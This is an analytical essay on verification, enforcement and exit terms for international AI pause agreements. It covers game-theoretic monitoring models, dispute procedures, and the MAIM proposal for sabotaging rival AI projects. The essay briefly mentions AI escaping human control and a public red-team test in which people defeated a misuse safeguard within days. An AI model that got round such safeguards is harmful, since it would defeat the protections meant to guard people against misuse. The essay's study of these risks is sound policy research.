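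An agreement on AI therefore can't rest on a promise to behave well after a breakout. It has to make the breakout unattractive beforehand.

### How likely and how early detection has to be

Mathematicians have studied this task since the 1960s with *inspection games*. In these models, an inspector checks whether another party is keeping a legal obligation that it may have an interest in violating (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996, *Inspection games in arms control*).

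Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives a simple version. A state that complies gets 0. If it cheats, it gains *d* when the inspector misses the violation and loses *b* when the inspector finds it. Complying is the better choice when the chance of detection is above

*d* / (*b* + *d*)

If the gain from cheating equals the penalty for being caught, inspectors need to catch more than half of all violations to deter it. They need to catch more than three quarters if the gain is three times the penalty, and more than a quarter if the penalty is three times the gain. Deterrence is difficult in a treaty between great powers because the main penalty available is the loss of the agreement.

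Detection also has to come early enough. Avenhaus considers a facility that faces a thorough inspection at the end of each year, which always exposes cheating, and whose operator gains more the longer a violation goes unnoticed. With no other inspection, the penalty has to exceed the value of a full year's cheating. If there is also one perfect inspection during the year, and the operator can see when it happens, the best time for it is halfway through. The operator can then cheat for at most half a year, so the penalty only has to exceed half the value of a full year's cheating. If the operator has to plan without knowing the date, the penalty only has to exceed about 37% of that value. Unpredictable inspections can therefore make up for weak punishment, which is useful when the parties are too powerful to punish.

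False alarms create a commitment problem for the inspectors too. If investigating them is burdensome, an inspector who feels sure that a state is honest would rather not inspect, and a state that expects no inspection will cheat. Avenhaus finds that the inspector can solve this problem by announcing a strict enough inspection policy in advance, provided the state believes it. A treaty that requires inspections even when relations are good would provide this commitment.

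*Unannounced Interim Inspections* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2010) distinguishes inspectors who want to find a violation as soon as possible from inspectors with a deadline, after which a finding counts as a failure. The nuclear deadline is based on the *conversion time*, the time a country would need to turn its material into the metal parts of a bomb. Inspectors' target times for detection have ranged from 7–10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium to three months for spent reactor fuel. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, concluded from almost 40 years of arms control that the only workable standard was to detect militarily significant violations in time to respond.

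For AI, the deadline is the end of the *response window*, the time in which a party can still respond to a rival's breakout before losing its position. Conversion time changes little from year to year because it depends on physics and chemistry, but the response window in an AI agreement could shrink even while both sides comply.

### Gan's agreement game

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan models a 36-month pause between a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. Both stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. At each review date, each government decides whether to keep pausing or to advance in secret.

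The payoffs come from a few assumed values. Survival is worth 1 to each country. Strategic control is worth another 4, which the countries split equally unless one breaks out and the other doesn't respond, in which case the first gets all 4. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A country in a mutual pause therefore gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, and a country whose breakout succeeds gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. The table lists the leader's payoff first.

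| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Without monitoring this is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries race and get 1.0.

Monitoring makes a breakout less attractive because the leader may discover it in time to restart its own programme, which would give both countries the race payoff of 1.0. Restarting is a credible threat because waiting would give the leader only 0.6. Compared with the 2.5 it gets from complying, the follower gains 0.7 if its breakout succeeds and loses 1.5 if the leader discovers it in time. The expected gain and loss are equal when the chance of timely discovery is 0.7 / (0.7 + 1.5), or about 32%. Above that, the follower does better on average by complying.

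The required chance is so low because cooperation is already worth a lot, and a failed breakout would end it. But that still leaves a breakout with a 68% chance of success, so a government that broke out anyway, because it misjudged its chances or cared more about winning than its rival had assumed, would probably succeed. Deterrence of this kind gives poor protection against a rival that doesn't calculate in the way the model assumes.

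To work out how much monitoring the two countries need, Gan measures it as *m*, the rate at which it would expose a breakout, in findings per month. If *w* is the response window in months, the chance of discovery within it is 1 − e^(−*mw*). Call the payoffs *C* for cooperation, *T* for a successful breakout and *R* for a race. To deter a breakout, the countries need

*m* ≥ ln[(*T* − *R*) / (*C* − *R*)] / *w*

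With Gan's payoffs, the logarithm is 0.383. The window starts at 12 months, so *m* has to be at least 0.032. At that rate, monitoring would take an average of 31 months to expose a breakout, but it would have a 32% chance of doing so in the first 12.

Monitoring also has to be worth paying for. Each country pays *ηm*, where *η* is the price of monitoring, and will refuse an agreement that leaves it worse off than a race. This sets an upper limit:

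*m* ≤ (*C* − *R*) / *η*

Gan sets *η* at 27, so neither country will accept more than 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056 findings a month. An agreement can hold only if deterrence requires no more monitoring than both countries will accept. With these numbers, the response window must be at least 0.383 / 0.0556, or 6.89 months.

The upper limit also shows how hard it would be to get better odds than 68%. At the start of the pause, the most monitoring either country would accept gives a 49% chance of timely discovery. Cutting a breakout's chance of success to 10% would lower each country's payoff by about 5.2, more than three times what each gains by cooperating instead of racing.

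### Why the window shrinks

The follower needs 12 months to close a six-month gap because most of its early progress (81% in Gan's calibration) comes from ideas that spread from the leader. As the gap narrows, the follower has less left to learn from the leader and must rely on its own slower research.

During the pause, both countries keep adding chips to serve customers and do safety research. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of research, so a secret programme could work twice as fast after a year. The follower would start from the same capability as before but catch up sooner.

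| Month of the pause | Time to catch up (months) | Findings per month needed | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

From month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, each country would do better by racing than by cooperating. By month 24, the two countries could still deter a breakout, but the monitoring would leave each with 0.70, compared with 1.0 from racing. Neither country's AI has improved, and the gap between them is the same as on the first day, so a government that watched only the gap would miss the change. In Powell's cases, by contrast, the balance of power visibly shifts.

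A detection standard that is adequate at first can also become too slow. Suppose an agreement requires inspectors to find any breakout within a year. If the follower broke out at month 12 and inspectors found it ten months later, they would have met the standard, but the follower would have overtaken the leader more than a month before the discovery.

How long cooperation can last depends heavily on the price of monitoring. If the price were halved, cooperation could last until month 31.8, after which the pause would end before a breakout could succeed. If it were doubled, no agreement could start. Slow responses also shorten cooperation. If the leader needs one month to restart its programme, cooperation can last only until month 14.8, and if it needs two, until month 10.9. A government might easily spend two months arguing over whether the evidence was good enough.

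### How far to trust the dates

Gan describes the payoffs and the price of monitoring as illustrative and says the values placed on survival and control are not based on evidence. Raising the value of control from 4 to 8 in Gan's formulas increases the required chance of timely discovery from 32% to 50% and ends cooperation around month 11.

The assumed chances of catastrophe matter even more. The 10% and 40% in the game are meant to represent what governments believe, and they are lower than the risks in the AI Futures Project scenario on which Gan bases the rest of the model. In that scenario, a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe and a 36-month pause carries a 2.3% chance. With those figures, the leader would at first rather let the follower win than restart the race, so its threat to restart it would not be credible. After about six months of safety research, the risk of a race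 falls enough to make the threat credible, but cooperation lasts only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a safer version of the scenario, where a race carries a 28% risk, the threat is credible immediately, but cooperation is worth less and the agreement fails almost at once. The 18.9-month result therefore depends on favourable assumptions about what governments believe.

The follower in the main example also does little research of its own. The leader could match that research with 1.7% of its compute, and the follower depends on borrowed ideas for the rest of its progress. Gan tries followers that are equally far behind but do more of their own research. The first column below gives the share of the leader's compute needed to match each follower's research.

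| Follower's own research, as a share of the leader's compute | Time to catch up at the start (months) | Cooperation can last until |
|---|---|---|
| about 2% | 12.0 | month 18.9 |
| about 7% | 9.1 | month 8.0 |
| about 18% | 7.6 | month 2.5 |
| 50% | 6.0 | never starts |
| 100% | 4.4 | never starts |

China could move down this table quickly if Huawei narrows Nvidia's lead in high-bandwidth memory as fast as Epoch AI projects. Memory is only a rough guide to research capacity, but the trend is bad for an agreement that starts late. Halving the cost of monitoring would also help, because the countries would then need a window of only 3.45 months, and even a follower with as much compute as the leader could join an agreement.

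If the two countries have equally capable AI, any breakout puts the cheater ahead immediately, and no amount of monitoring can prevent that. An agreement then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. Cooperation can last until month 12.4 if a decisive lead requires gaining 12 months' worth of full-speed progress, but it can never start if six months' worth is enough.

The leader could cheat too, and China would presumably worry about this more than anything else in the table. Gan fixes the follower's window for responding to an American breakout at 12 months. If that window also shrinks as compute grows, cooperation may end at month 12.4 instead of 18.9. The agreement also ends sooner, at month 2.9, if the leader expects 60% of the control after a race rather than half, because the follower then has less to gain from cooperating.

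Gan may be too pessimistic in assuming that a country has lost its position once its rival overtakes the frozen frontier. In the main example, even if the follower broke out on the first day and the leader waited the full 36 months before restarting, the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A breakout would then bring only a temporary lead, and its value would depend on what a country could do while ahead, such as attack.

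The cost of monitoring includes only resources such as staff and equipment, not the secrets that inspections expose. Suppose exposing secrets added 0.5 to each country's cost, however much monitoring they chose. They would then need a window of 10.3 months, and cooperation would end before month 6. If more monitoring exposed more secrets, this would have the same effect as raising the price of monitoring, and doubling that price is enough to rule out an agreement. Gan also assumes that each additional finding per month costs the same. That is doubtful for small-scale research, where finding a project even slightly sooner could be very expensive.

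In the model, findings are always true and both sides accept them. If false alarms were possible, a country could restart a race against a rival that had complied. A one in five chance of this would lower the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.2, and the chance of catching a real breakout in time would have to rise from 32% to 45%.

Even when monitoring meets both of Gan's conditions, the two countries may still race. If a government expects its rival to cheat, it does better by racing, which gives it a payoff of 1.0. Pausing gives it 1.0 only if it discovers the breakout in time, and 0.6 otherwise. Monitoring has only turned the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Fearon thinks it far-fetched that two states would fail to coordinate if that were their only problem, since they can talk. But a government planning a breakout would also tell its rival that it was pausing, so talk alone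 would prove little.

### Slowing the clock

The countries could lengthen the agreement by making cooperation safer. In Gan's scenario, the follower does less effective safety research than the leader. If the agreement required equally good work from both and inspectors could verify its quality, the chance of a catastrophe during a 36-month pause would fall by about a third. Applying the same reduction to the game raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6 and extends cooperation from month 18.9 to month 25.5. Inspectors would have to check the quality of research as well as its absence, but the agreement would still last longer if this raised the price of monitoring by less than 27%.

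Gan also suggests that regular renewal might help, but that depends on the loser of a breakout being able to recover.

A cap on compute growth would deal with the cause of the shrinking window. Fearon points out that a rising state may want to limit the sources of its future strength, because this can remove a rival's reason to attack. A cap would apply that idea to both countries. In Gan's equations, a follower whose compute did not grow would take about 15 months to catch up, whether it broke out in the first month or the fiftieth. The required monitoring would also stay the same, so the agreement would have no built-in expiry date.

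Slower growth would give the countries more time. Rodriguez and Cox describe Plan A as capping growth at one doubling a year through tradable permits for compute. At that rate, by the same equations, the follower's catch-up time would stay above 6.89 months for roughly three and a half years, more than twice as long as in the main example. But Plan A's pause is supposed to last five years, so the countries would still need cheaper monitoring or a tighter cap towards the end.

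Under the cap, both countries would give up some of the commercial value of new chips, which would make cooperation less valuable and breakout relatively more tempting. A follower could also move the chips that serve its customers into secret research. If that doubled its research compute, its catch-up time under a complete freeze would fall from about 15 months to under 13. That is still long enough to be comfortable, and inspectors could plan for it because they would know the total number of chips.

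Hidden chips and better algorithms are more serious problems. If a country could keep adding to its hidden capacity, the window would keep shrinking whatever happened at declared facilities. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithms become six times more efficient each year, which is faster than the fourfold yearly growth in compute that Gan's clock is based on. If secret research continued at close to that pace, and better methods sped up a breakout as much as extra chips would, freezing the number of chips would remove less than half of the problem.

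## What happens when a party cheats or wants to leave?

Monitoring deters a breakout only if the other parties act on what they learn. No court or police force can make the United States or China keep an agreement, so any response has to come from governments willing to accept its consequences.

### From suspicion to response

Scher and colleagues borrow much of their dispute procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention. It has four stages:

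1. A government that suspects a violation notifies the suspected party and the agreement's council. The suspected party has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten.
2. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the council can collect documents, hold closed technical meetings or order an inspection. The host country must open the site within 24 hours. Until then, officials may watch it and search anyone leaving.
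3. If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the violator give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions".
4. Protective actions include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes that disable facilities. They are a last resort. Except in emergencies, trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council come first.

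The fixed deadlines add up to six days, about half the time that a thousand H100s would need to reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP. The council's decisions could take much longer. It could order an inspection only by consensus, so the United States and China, its founding members, could each block inspections of their own sites. The earlier *Tentative Draft* from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies avoids this by letting a majority of its larger council decide. But a great power is less likely to sign an agreement that lets other countries outvote it.

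Even after a veto, both drafts would let a government take protective actions itself if it had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence. In practice, that government would also judge the evidence. It would have to announce what it was targeting and when it would stop. In the *Tentative Draft*, the other parties promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews the action afterwards. That promise is hard to believe, because a government whose data centre had just been bombed would be under great pressure to retaliate, especially if it had done nothing wrong.

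Other proposals rely on milder penalties. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends regular compliance reviews that would damage a violator's reputation, along with a dispute process like the World Trade Organization's. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects great powers to comply mainly to protect their reputations, unless they hold digital keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can stop development by withholding them. Withholding a key would be much faster than imposing sanctions. But each government would have to give its rival a way to shut down its data centres, and both would have to trust the hardware.

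### Why a threat may not be credible

The economist Scott Barrett has studied why some environmental treaties change what countries do and most don't. He writes in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) that punishments tend to become less credible as they become more severe.

The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases had a weak penalty. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But its limit for that period needed its own consent, so it could insist on one generous enough to cancel out the penalty. Other members could bar a violator from trading emission permits, but this would have hurt some of them too. Excluding a large seller would raise prices for countries that buy permits, and excluding a large buyer would lower them for countries that sell.

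The WTO's penalties worked better in a dispute over steel. After the United States imposed illegal tariffs in 2002, the European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a swing state. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, bans trade in the chemicals it restricts with countries outside the treaty. Members never had to impose the ban. The threat was credible because the ban would also have stopped production from moving to non-members.

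Withholding chips from a violator resembles the Montreal ban, because the seller loses revenue but slows the project that threatens it. Broad trade sanctions between the United States and China would be more like Kyoto's permit ban, because they would hurt the country imposing them without directly slowing the forbidden project. Restarting AI development would hurt the punisher most, because it would bring back the danger the agreement was meant to prevent.

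Stronger penalties can also lead to weaker rules. Barrett warns that countries facing a serious penalty for breaking a treaty may water it down so that the penalty never applies to them. Governments negotiating over AI could do this by setting a compute threshold so high that nobody would want to exceed it for years.

### Self-enforcing agreements

A treaty is *self-enforcing* if countries do better by joining and complying than by staying out or cheating, and if the other countries would want to punish a cheater. Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* (2005) argues that a treaty must change countries' incentives as well as tell them what to do.

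*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) shows why deterring cheating gets harder as more countries join. Suppose each country that cooperates loses 3.5 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. If four countries cooperate, each gets 4 − 3.5 = 0.5. If one then cheats, the other three get −0.5 each if they continue to cooperate and 0 if they all stop, so their threat to stop is credible. If ten countries cooperate, each gets 6.5. If one then cheats, the other nine still get 5.5 each by continuing, so they won't stop cooperating to punish it.

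This favours starting with two countries, since restraint is usually worth little to one if the other is racing. Even then, a threat to race forever may not be credible. In Gan's example, both countries do better in a pause than in a race, so after a failed breakout both would want to return to the pause. A government that expected such quick forgiveness would have little reason not to cheat. In Barrett's model, the cheater must first make amends by cooperating for a while when the other countries do not. The other countries gain from this, so they have no reason to waive it. Making a violator surrender chips, as Scher and colleagues propose, could have the same effect, provided the violator has not already gained a decisive lead.

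Barrett also finds that a punishment strong enough to stop countries leaving will stop them cheating too, because the most harm a cheater can do is to behave as if it had left. This does not hold for a secret AI project, because rivals who don't know about it keep pausing, whereas they could restart their own programmes if the country left openly. An AI agreement should therefore punish cheating more severely than leaving, so that a government that wants out has a reason to say so.

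### A long future makes the first bargain harder

Governments have to settle an agreement's terms before they can enforce it. Fearon (1998) models both steps in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* and finds that when governments care more about the future, agreements are easier to enforce but harder to negotiate.

Suppose cooperation gives two states a total benefit of 1 a year to divide. A state that cheats gets 2 a year until the other notices. Cooperation then ends for good, and each state loses 1 a year. The middle column shows the limits from the paper's formula if each state values a benefit one year away at about 61% of an immediate one. The last column shows the limits for more patient states, which value that later benefit at about 78% of an immediate one.

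| Division of the benefit | Slowest detection that still deters cheating | The same for more patient states |
|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 17 months | 33 months |
| 80–20 | 12 months | 25 months |

Patient states are easier to deter because they care more about losing future cooperation. An uneven deal needs faster detection because the state with the smaller share of the benefits has less to lose by cheating. A pause that preserves the American lead could therefore need faster detection, since China might see itself as getting the smaller share.

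Patience also gives each state more reason to hold out for better terms, because it will live with those terms for longer. In Fearon's model, the change that doubles the time allowed for detection also doubles the average wait for a deal. The model includes only two deals, and Fearon acknowledges that compromise offers might shorten the wait.

In 1955 the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. An American president who expected the country's lead in AI to grow could make the same argument for delaying an agreement. The exact terms would be especially worth bargaining over if the halt lasted decades, as Scher and colleagues envisage.

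### Why leaving an AI agreement can be decisive

The steel dispute lasted about 20 months, and the threat of European tariffs still worked at the end. The 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere also left time to respond, because each side could detect the other's tests and resume its own. But in Gan's main example, a country has at most 12 months to respond to a breakout.

A country whose rival gains control of a superintelligence may be unable to retaliate. Fearon sees the same problem in civil wars, where a faction that seizes the state may permanently weaken its opponents. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) therefore judges the stability of an AI agreement largely by how much defecting first would improve a country's chance of winning the restarted race, with a smaller improvement making the agreement more stable.

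Finke compares the exit rules of eight earlier agreements, counting the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol as one.

| Agreement | Planned duration | Withdrawals |
|---|---|---|
| START I | 15 years, renewable | none; later treaties replaced it |
| Washington Naval Treaty | at least 14 years or so | Japan gave notice, which ended the treaty |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 25 years, later made indefinite | North Korea, though many members don't accept its withdrawal as valid |
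| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | unlimited | none |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | unlimited | United States in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | unlimited | none |
| Paris Agreement on climate change | no end date | United States, twice |
| Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol | no end date | none |

None of these treaties specifies conditions in the world that would end its restrictions. Their exit rules mostly cover a country that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose. Several let a country withdraw if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, and in practice the country decides for itself whether they have. A low number of withdrawals doesn't show that countries are complying. No country has left the Biological Weapons Convention, but the Soviet Union violated it on a huge scale.

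International law generally forbids withdrawal from a treaty that has no exit clause, but it makes exceptions if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or if circumstances have changed fundamentally. Finke would leave out an exit clause if no country outside the agreement could develop frontier AI. Otherwise, members need a legal way to respond to an outsider that is catching up.

Finke recommends four months' notice in that case, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. Members could then resume development before an outsider finished building. The *Tentative Draft* requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing country must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. It would still face protective actions afterwards. These terms would prevent a dangerous exit if the country obeyed them. But a government with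 thousands of data centres would be very reluctant to give them up, and might stop cooperating, as Russia did with New START in 2023.

### Planning the end of a pause

A planned end would give governments less reason to leave early. Finke suggests a five-year agreement that sets up an organisation to propose conditions for raising the compute limit. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties had not agreed on conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

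Under this plan, a government that wanted to race could refuse every condition and every extension until the agreement expired. If the pause continued by default, a country that benefited from it could keep it from ending. Each default favors one side, so governments are likely to bargain hard over which one to adopt.

The conditions for ending a pause are difficult to write. A fixed date is easy to check but is weak evidence that AI has become safe. An absence of accidents is also weak evidence, because more capable systems may fail in new ways, and someone who wanted to prolong the pause could cause an accident on purpose. Finke considers progress in safety research and public preparedness the most accurate guide, but harder to verify. For example, in one test of a safeguard against misuse, people spent 3,000 hours trying to defeat it and none succeeded on all ten tasks. When the developers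 opened the test to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

Scher and colleagues would wait for stronger evidence, such as years of success in solving alignment problems and expert agreement that the methods would work on superintelligence.

Finke envisages raising the compute limit in steps, which would avoid a sudden race on the day the limit ends. If computing power kept doubling every six months, as in Gan's model, there would be about a thousand times as much after five years, and developers could spend the final months preparing to use it. With small steps, inspectors could study each new generation of models before allowing the next.

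### States that never join

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but other countries continued, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. A lasting agreement therefore has to deal with countries that stay outside it.

MIRI argues that a coalition could do this by controlling chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. If the members included the United States, China, Taiwan and the Netherlands, an outsider would find it almost impossible to make or buy the most advanced chips. The outsider's existing chips would gradually wear out, and inspectors would check that it was not renting computing power from members. Members would also forbid their citizens and companies to help with banned research abroad, since even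 a few experts who moved there could make a large difference.

The coalition would offer outsiders technical help and supervised computing power for beneficial uses, and would pay part of poorer countries' monitoring costs. Those that refused to join could face import bans on their AI services, sanctions and, if they pursued superintelligence, sabotage. MIRI cites the treatment of North Korea and Iran as precedents. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions, which makes it a discouraging precedent. The world has so far survived that failure, but if MIRI is right about superintelligence, it could not count on surviving a similar one.

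China's growing chip industry threatens this plan mainly if China stays outside the coalition. MIRI acknowledges that China is trying to reproduce every step of the supply chain but expects slow progress. Epoch AI's projection of Huawei's high-bandwidth memory supply suggests progress may be faster. If China succeeded, a coalition without it could neither deny it chips nor stop it from selling them to others. If China joined, its factories would give the coalition more leverage over everyone else, but the threat to cut off its chips would deter China less each year.

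Better algorithms would help outsiders even if the chip controls held. MIRI thinks a country with little computing power would need many years of research to overcome the coalition's advantage. A country that had 1,000 H100s and needed the equivalent of 100,000 would close that gap in about four years if algorithmic efficiency improved threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues use. At the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues estimate, it would take about two and a half years. A research ban among members should slow the country's progress considerably, because an isolated country would have to make most of the discoveries itself.

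## What is the case for sabotaging a rival's AI project when no agreement is possible?

An agreement does not bind a country that refuses to sign it. A government that fears such a country's AI project can race against it, accept the danger or try to stop the project. *Preventive sabotage* means damaging or disrupting a rival's project, by cyber or physical attack, to prevent a future shift of power.

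The best-known case for sabotage is *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI. They propose *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), a deterrence regime in which states sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance before it succeeds. They hope that states will expect sabotage and therefore not make such a bid.

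### Deterrence, delay and enforcement

A government might use sabotage to deter a rival, to delay one or to enforce a treaty, though people often discuss these uses as one policy.

A government has to make its threat known to deter a rival. In the podcast interview *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks describes MAIM as a threat to sabotage a rival's project only if the rival goes too far, so nobody has to carry out the sabotage if the threat works.

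A government that only wants to gain time can sabotage a rival's project in secret. But if the rival mistakes the damage for an accident, it has no new reason to hold back and will probably repair the damage and carry on. Other countries learn nothing from the sabotage either. Secret sabotage might therefore succeed for years without deterring anyone.

When states use force to uphold a treaty, as with the "protective actions" in the draft by Scher and colleagues, they enforce a written limit, normally after a complaint and a chance for the accused country to explain. A country that stays within the limit should be safe. Under MAIM, by contrast, each state decides for itself what it will not tolerate.

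Sabotage can also be obvious even when nobody knows who did it. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that this is enough for deterrence, because a government may hold back if it expects sabotage, whoever the attacker is. That is plausible, since a government that had lost two projects to unknown attackers would hesitate to start a third. But it would not know whom to negotiate with or what would make the attacks stop.

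### The argument for MAIM

The argument begins with the claim that a rival's superintelligence would threaten other states whether or not the rival could control it. A state that did control one might quickly invent weapons no other state could match, including missile defences good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence. It could promise to use them only for peaceful purposes, but this would be another commitment problem. Hendrycks and Khoja note that such a promise from the United States would not reassure Russia. If the state lost control of its superintelligence, even its allies would be in danger.

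Hendrycks and Khoja think the most likely route to dominance is an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI does AI research without human involvement. In the podcast, Hendrycks imagines a company replacing about 200 researchers with 100,000 AI copies that each work 100 times as fast as a person. That would equal 10 million human researchers if speed and numbers were all that mattered, but experiments also need chips, so the real gain would be much smaller. A recursion could still turn a lead of a few months into a decisive one.

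This is the most speculative part of the argument. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by an American think tank, doubts that even AGI would automatically bring dominance, since a state would still have to turn it into wealth and military power. But MAIM can work even if this question remains unsettled, because leaders only have to believe that the threat is serious enough to act on.

States also need to be able to sabotage a rival's project. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier projects are too large to hide and that capable states could disrupt them today. Protecting the projects properly would take years and slow the developers down. This argument is convincing for the largest projects, but states cannot sabotage a small secret project that they have not found. Undetected projects are also the main weakness of a treaty, so MAIM does not solve that problem.

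Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to sabotage a rival's AI project if they have both the motive and the means. Intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology. Rendall and colleagues add that states have gone to war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, and that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. They think a government would be most likely to take such a risk again if a rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

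There is less evidence that governments already think this way. Hendrycks said in 2025 that he was describing where the world might be later, and that China was not talking about MAIM. By August 2026, Washington think tanks were at least discussing how to stop a rival. CNAS recommended that policymakers rehearse, in a scenario exercise, how and when they might act against a Chinese attempt to build AGI. The CNAS report discusses strikes as an extreme option, but the exercise would help policymakers find out whether any intervention makes sense. The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), a machine-written summary, makes the recommendation sound like a plan of attack.

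The last step in the argument is that governments which expect sabotage will not start the race. How likely sabotage has to be to deter them depends on how much they would lose if they were stopped. Suppose a project costs 1 and would be worth 10 if it succeeded. If sabotage destroys only the project, the government should go ahead unless it sees more than a 90% chance of being stopped. If being stopped also brings further losses of 5, from sanctions or more attacks, a 60% chance is enough to deter it, so the threat of escalation can matter as much as the sabotage itself.

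MAIM would also slow everyone down. A country in a race tries to hold back its rival while speeding up its own work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that under mutual deterrence, each country slows its own work too. That gives both sides more time for safety research without an agreement.

### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name alludes to *mutual assured destruction* (MAD), the situation in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after being attacked. MAD works by retaliation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how large the prize must be before a nuclear first strike is worthwhile:

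V = [I + (1 − π)D] / π

Here I is the cost of attacking, D is the damage from retaliation, and π is the chance that the attack destroys the victim's weapons before it can respond. If I is 1 and D is 100, an attack with a 90% chance of disarming the victim needs a prize worth about 12 to justify it. At 50% the prize has to be worth 102, and at 10% it has to be worth 910. When retaliation is likely, almost no prize is large enough to justify a first strike.

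The same paper argues that the loser of a race to AGI has no such protection, because it could not credibly threaten to strike back.

MAIM has to work by prevention, and Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. A nuclear power can respond after an attack if enough of its weapons survive, but a state that waits until its rival has a superintelligence may be too late. Early and accurate intelligence is therefore much more important under MAIM than under MAD.

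But MAIM has a more modest goal than MAD, which has had to help prevent nuclear war for generations. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold off superintelligence for some years, until states can move to a form of deterrence they can verify.

### Measures to make it more stable

If states simply guessed when their rivals might attack, one bad guess could start a war. Hendrycks and his colleagues propose several ways to reduce that danger:

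- **An escalation ladder.** States would set out a sequence of responses from mild to severe, so that an early, limited act of sabotage served as a warning. Hendrycks wants states to develop cyber options so that they need not resort to physical strikes, which he thinks would be "pretty needless".
- **Redlines.** States would tie their threats to particular activities, above all an intelligence recursion, and keep talking about where the limits are.
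- **City avoidance.** States would build AI facilities away from cities, so that an attack on one harmed fewer civilians. The idea comes from nuclear strategy, in which planners moved from targeting cities to targeting military bases.
- **Restraint in defending projects.** States would avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals saw it as a drastic escalation.
- **Transparency and verification.** States would let rivals see more of what they were doing, for example through checks on where chips are and inspections assisted by AI.

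Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain the advice not to make AI projects too secure, which seems backwards because governments normally try to protect valuable technology. If projects became highly resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, a rival could threaten only a missile attack, and deterrence would become dangerously unstable. A moderately vulnerable project gives a worried rival a less drastic option. Still, it would be hard to persuade a government to leave its most important project exposed on purpose.

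Hendrycks does not think every dangerous capability should be a redline. AI that could help design biological weapons would mainly benefit terrorists, so the superpowers share an interest in keeping terrorists from getting it. But AI that could locate a rival's hidden nuclear forces would threaten the balance between the superpowers.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that redlines need not be exact. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, but have not said how destructive it would have to be. No rival has taken down the American power grid, but this is weak evidence that vague threats work, because rivals have other reasons not to attack. Hendrycks himself mentions one, that the American and Chinese economies depend on each other.

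### When does preventive action pay?

Russia's growing strength before 1914, Fearon's example of a shift in power, also gave Germany a reason to fight early. German military leaders thought they could still defeat Russia alone, but feared that by 1917 they might lose a war against Russia and France together.

Debs and Monteiro (2014) point out in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments, which a state chooses to make, whereas much of the older theory treats such shifts as things that simply happen, like economic growth. Because the investment is a choice, a threat can deter it. In their model, if a rival can see the investment perfectly and can credibly threaten a preventive war, the state doesn't invest and the rival has no reason to attack, however large the shift would have been.

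This is the best theoretical support for MAIM. A superintelligence project is also expensive and yields results only later, so other states would have time to respond if they could see it.

In their appendix, Debs and Monteiro (2016) write the effect of a new weapon as
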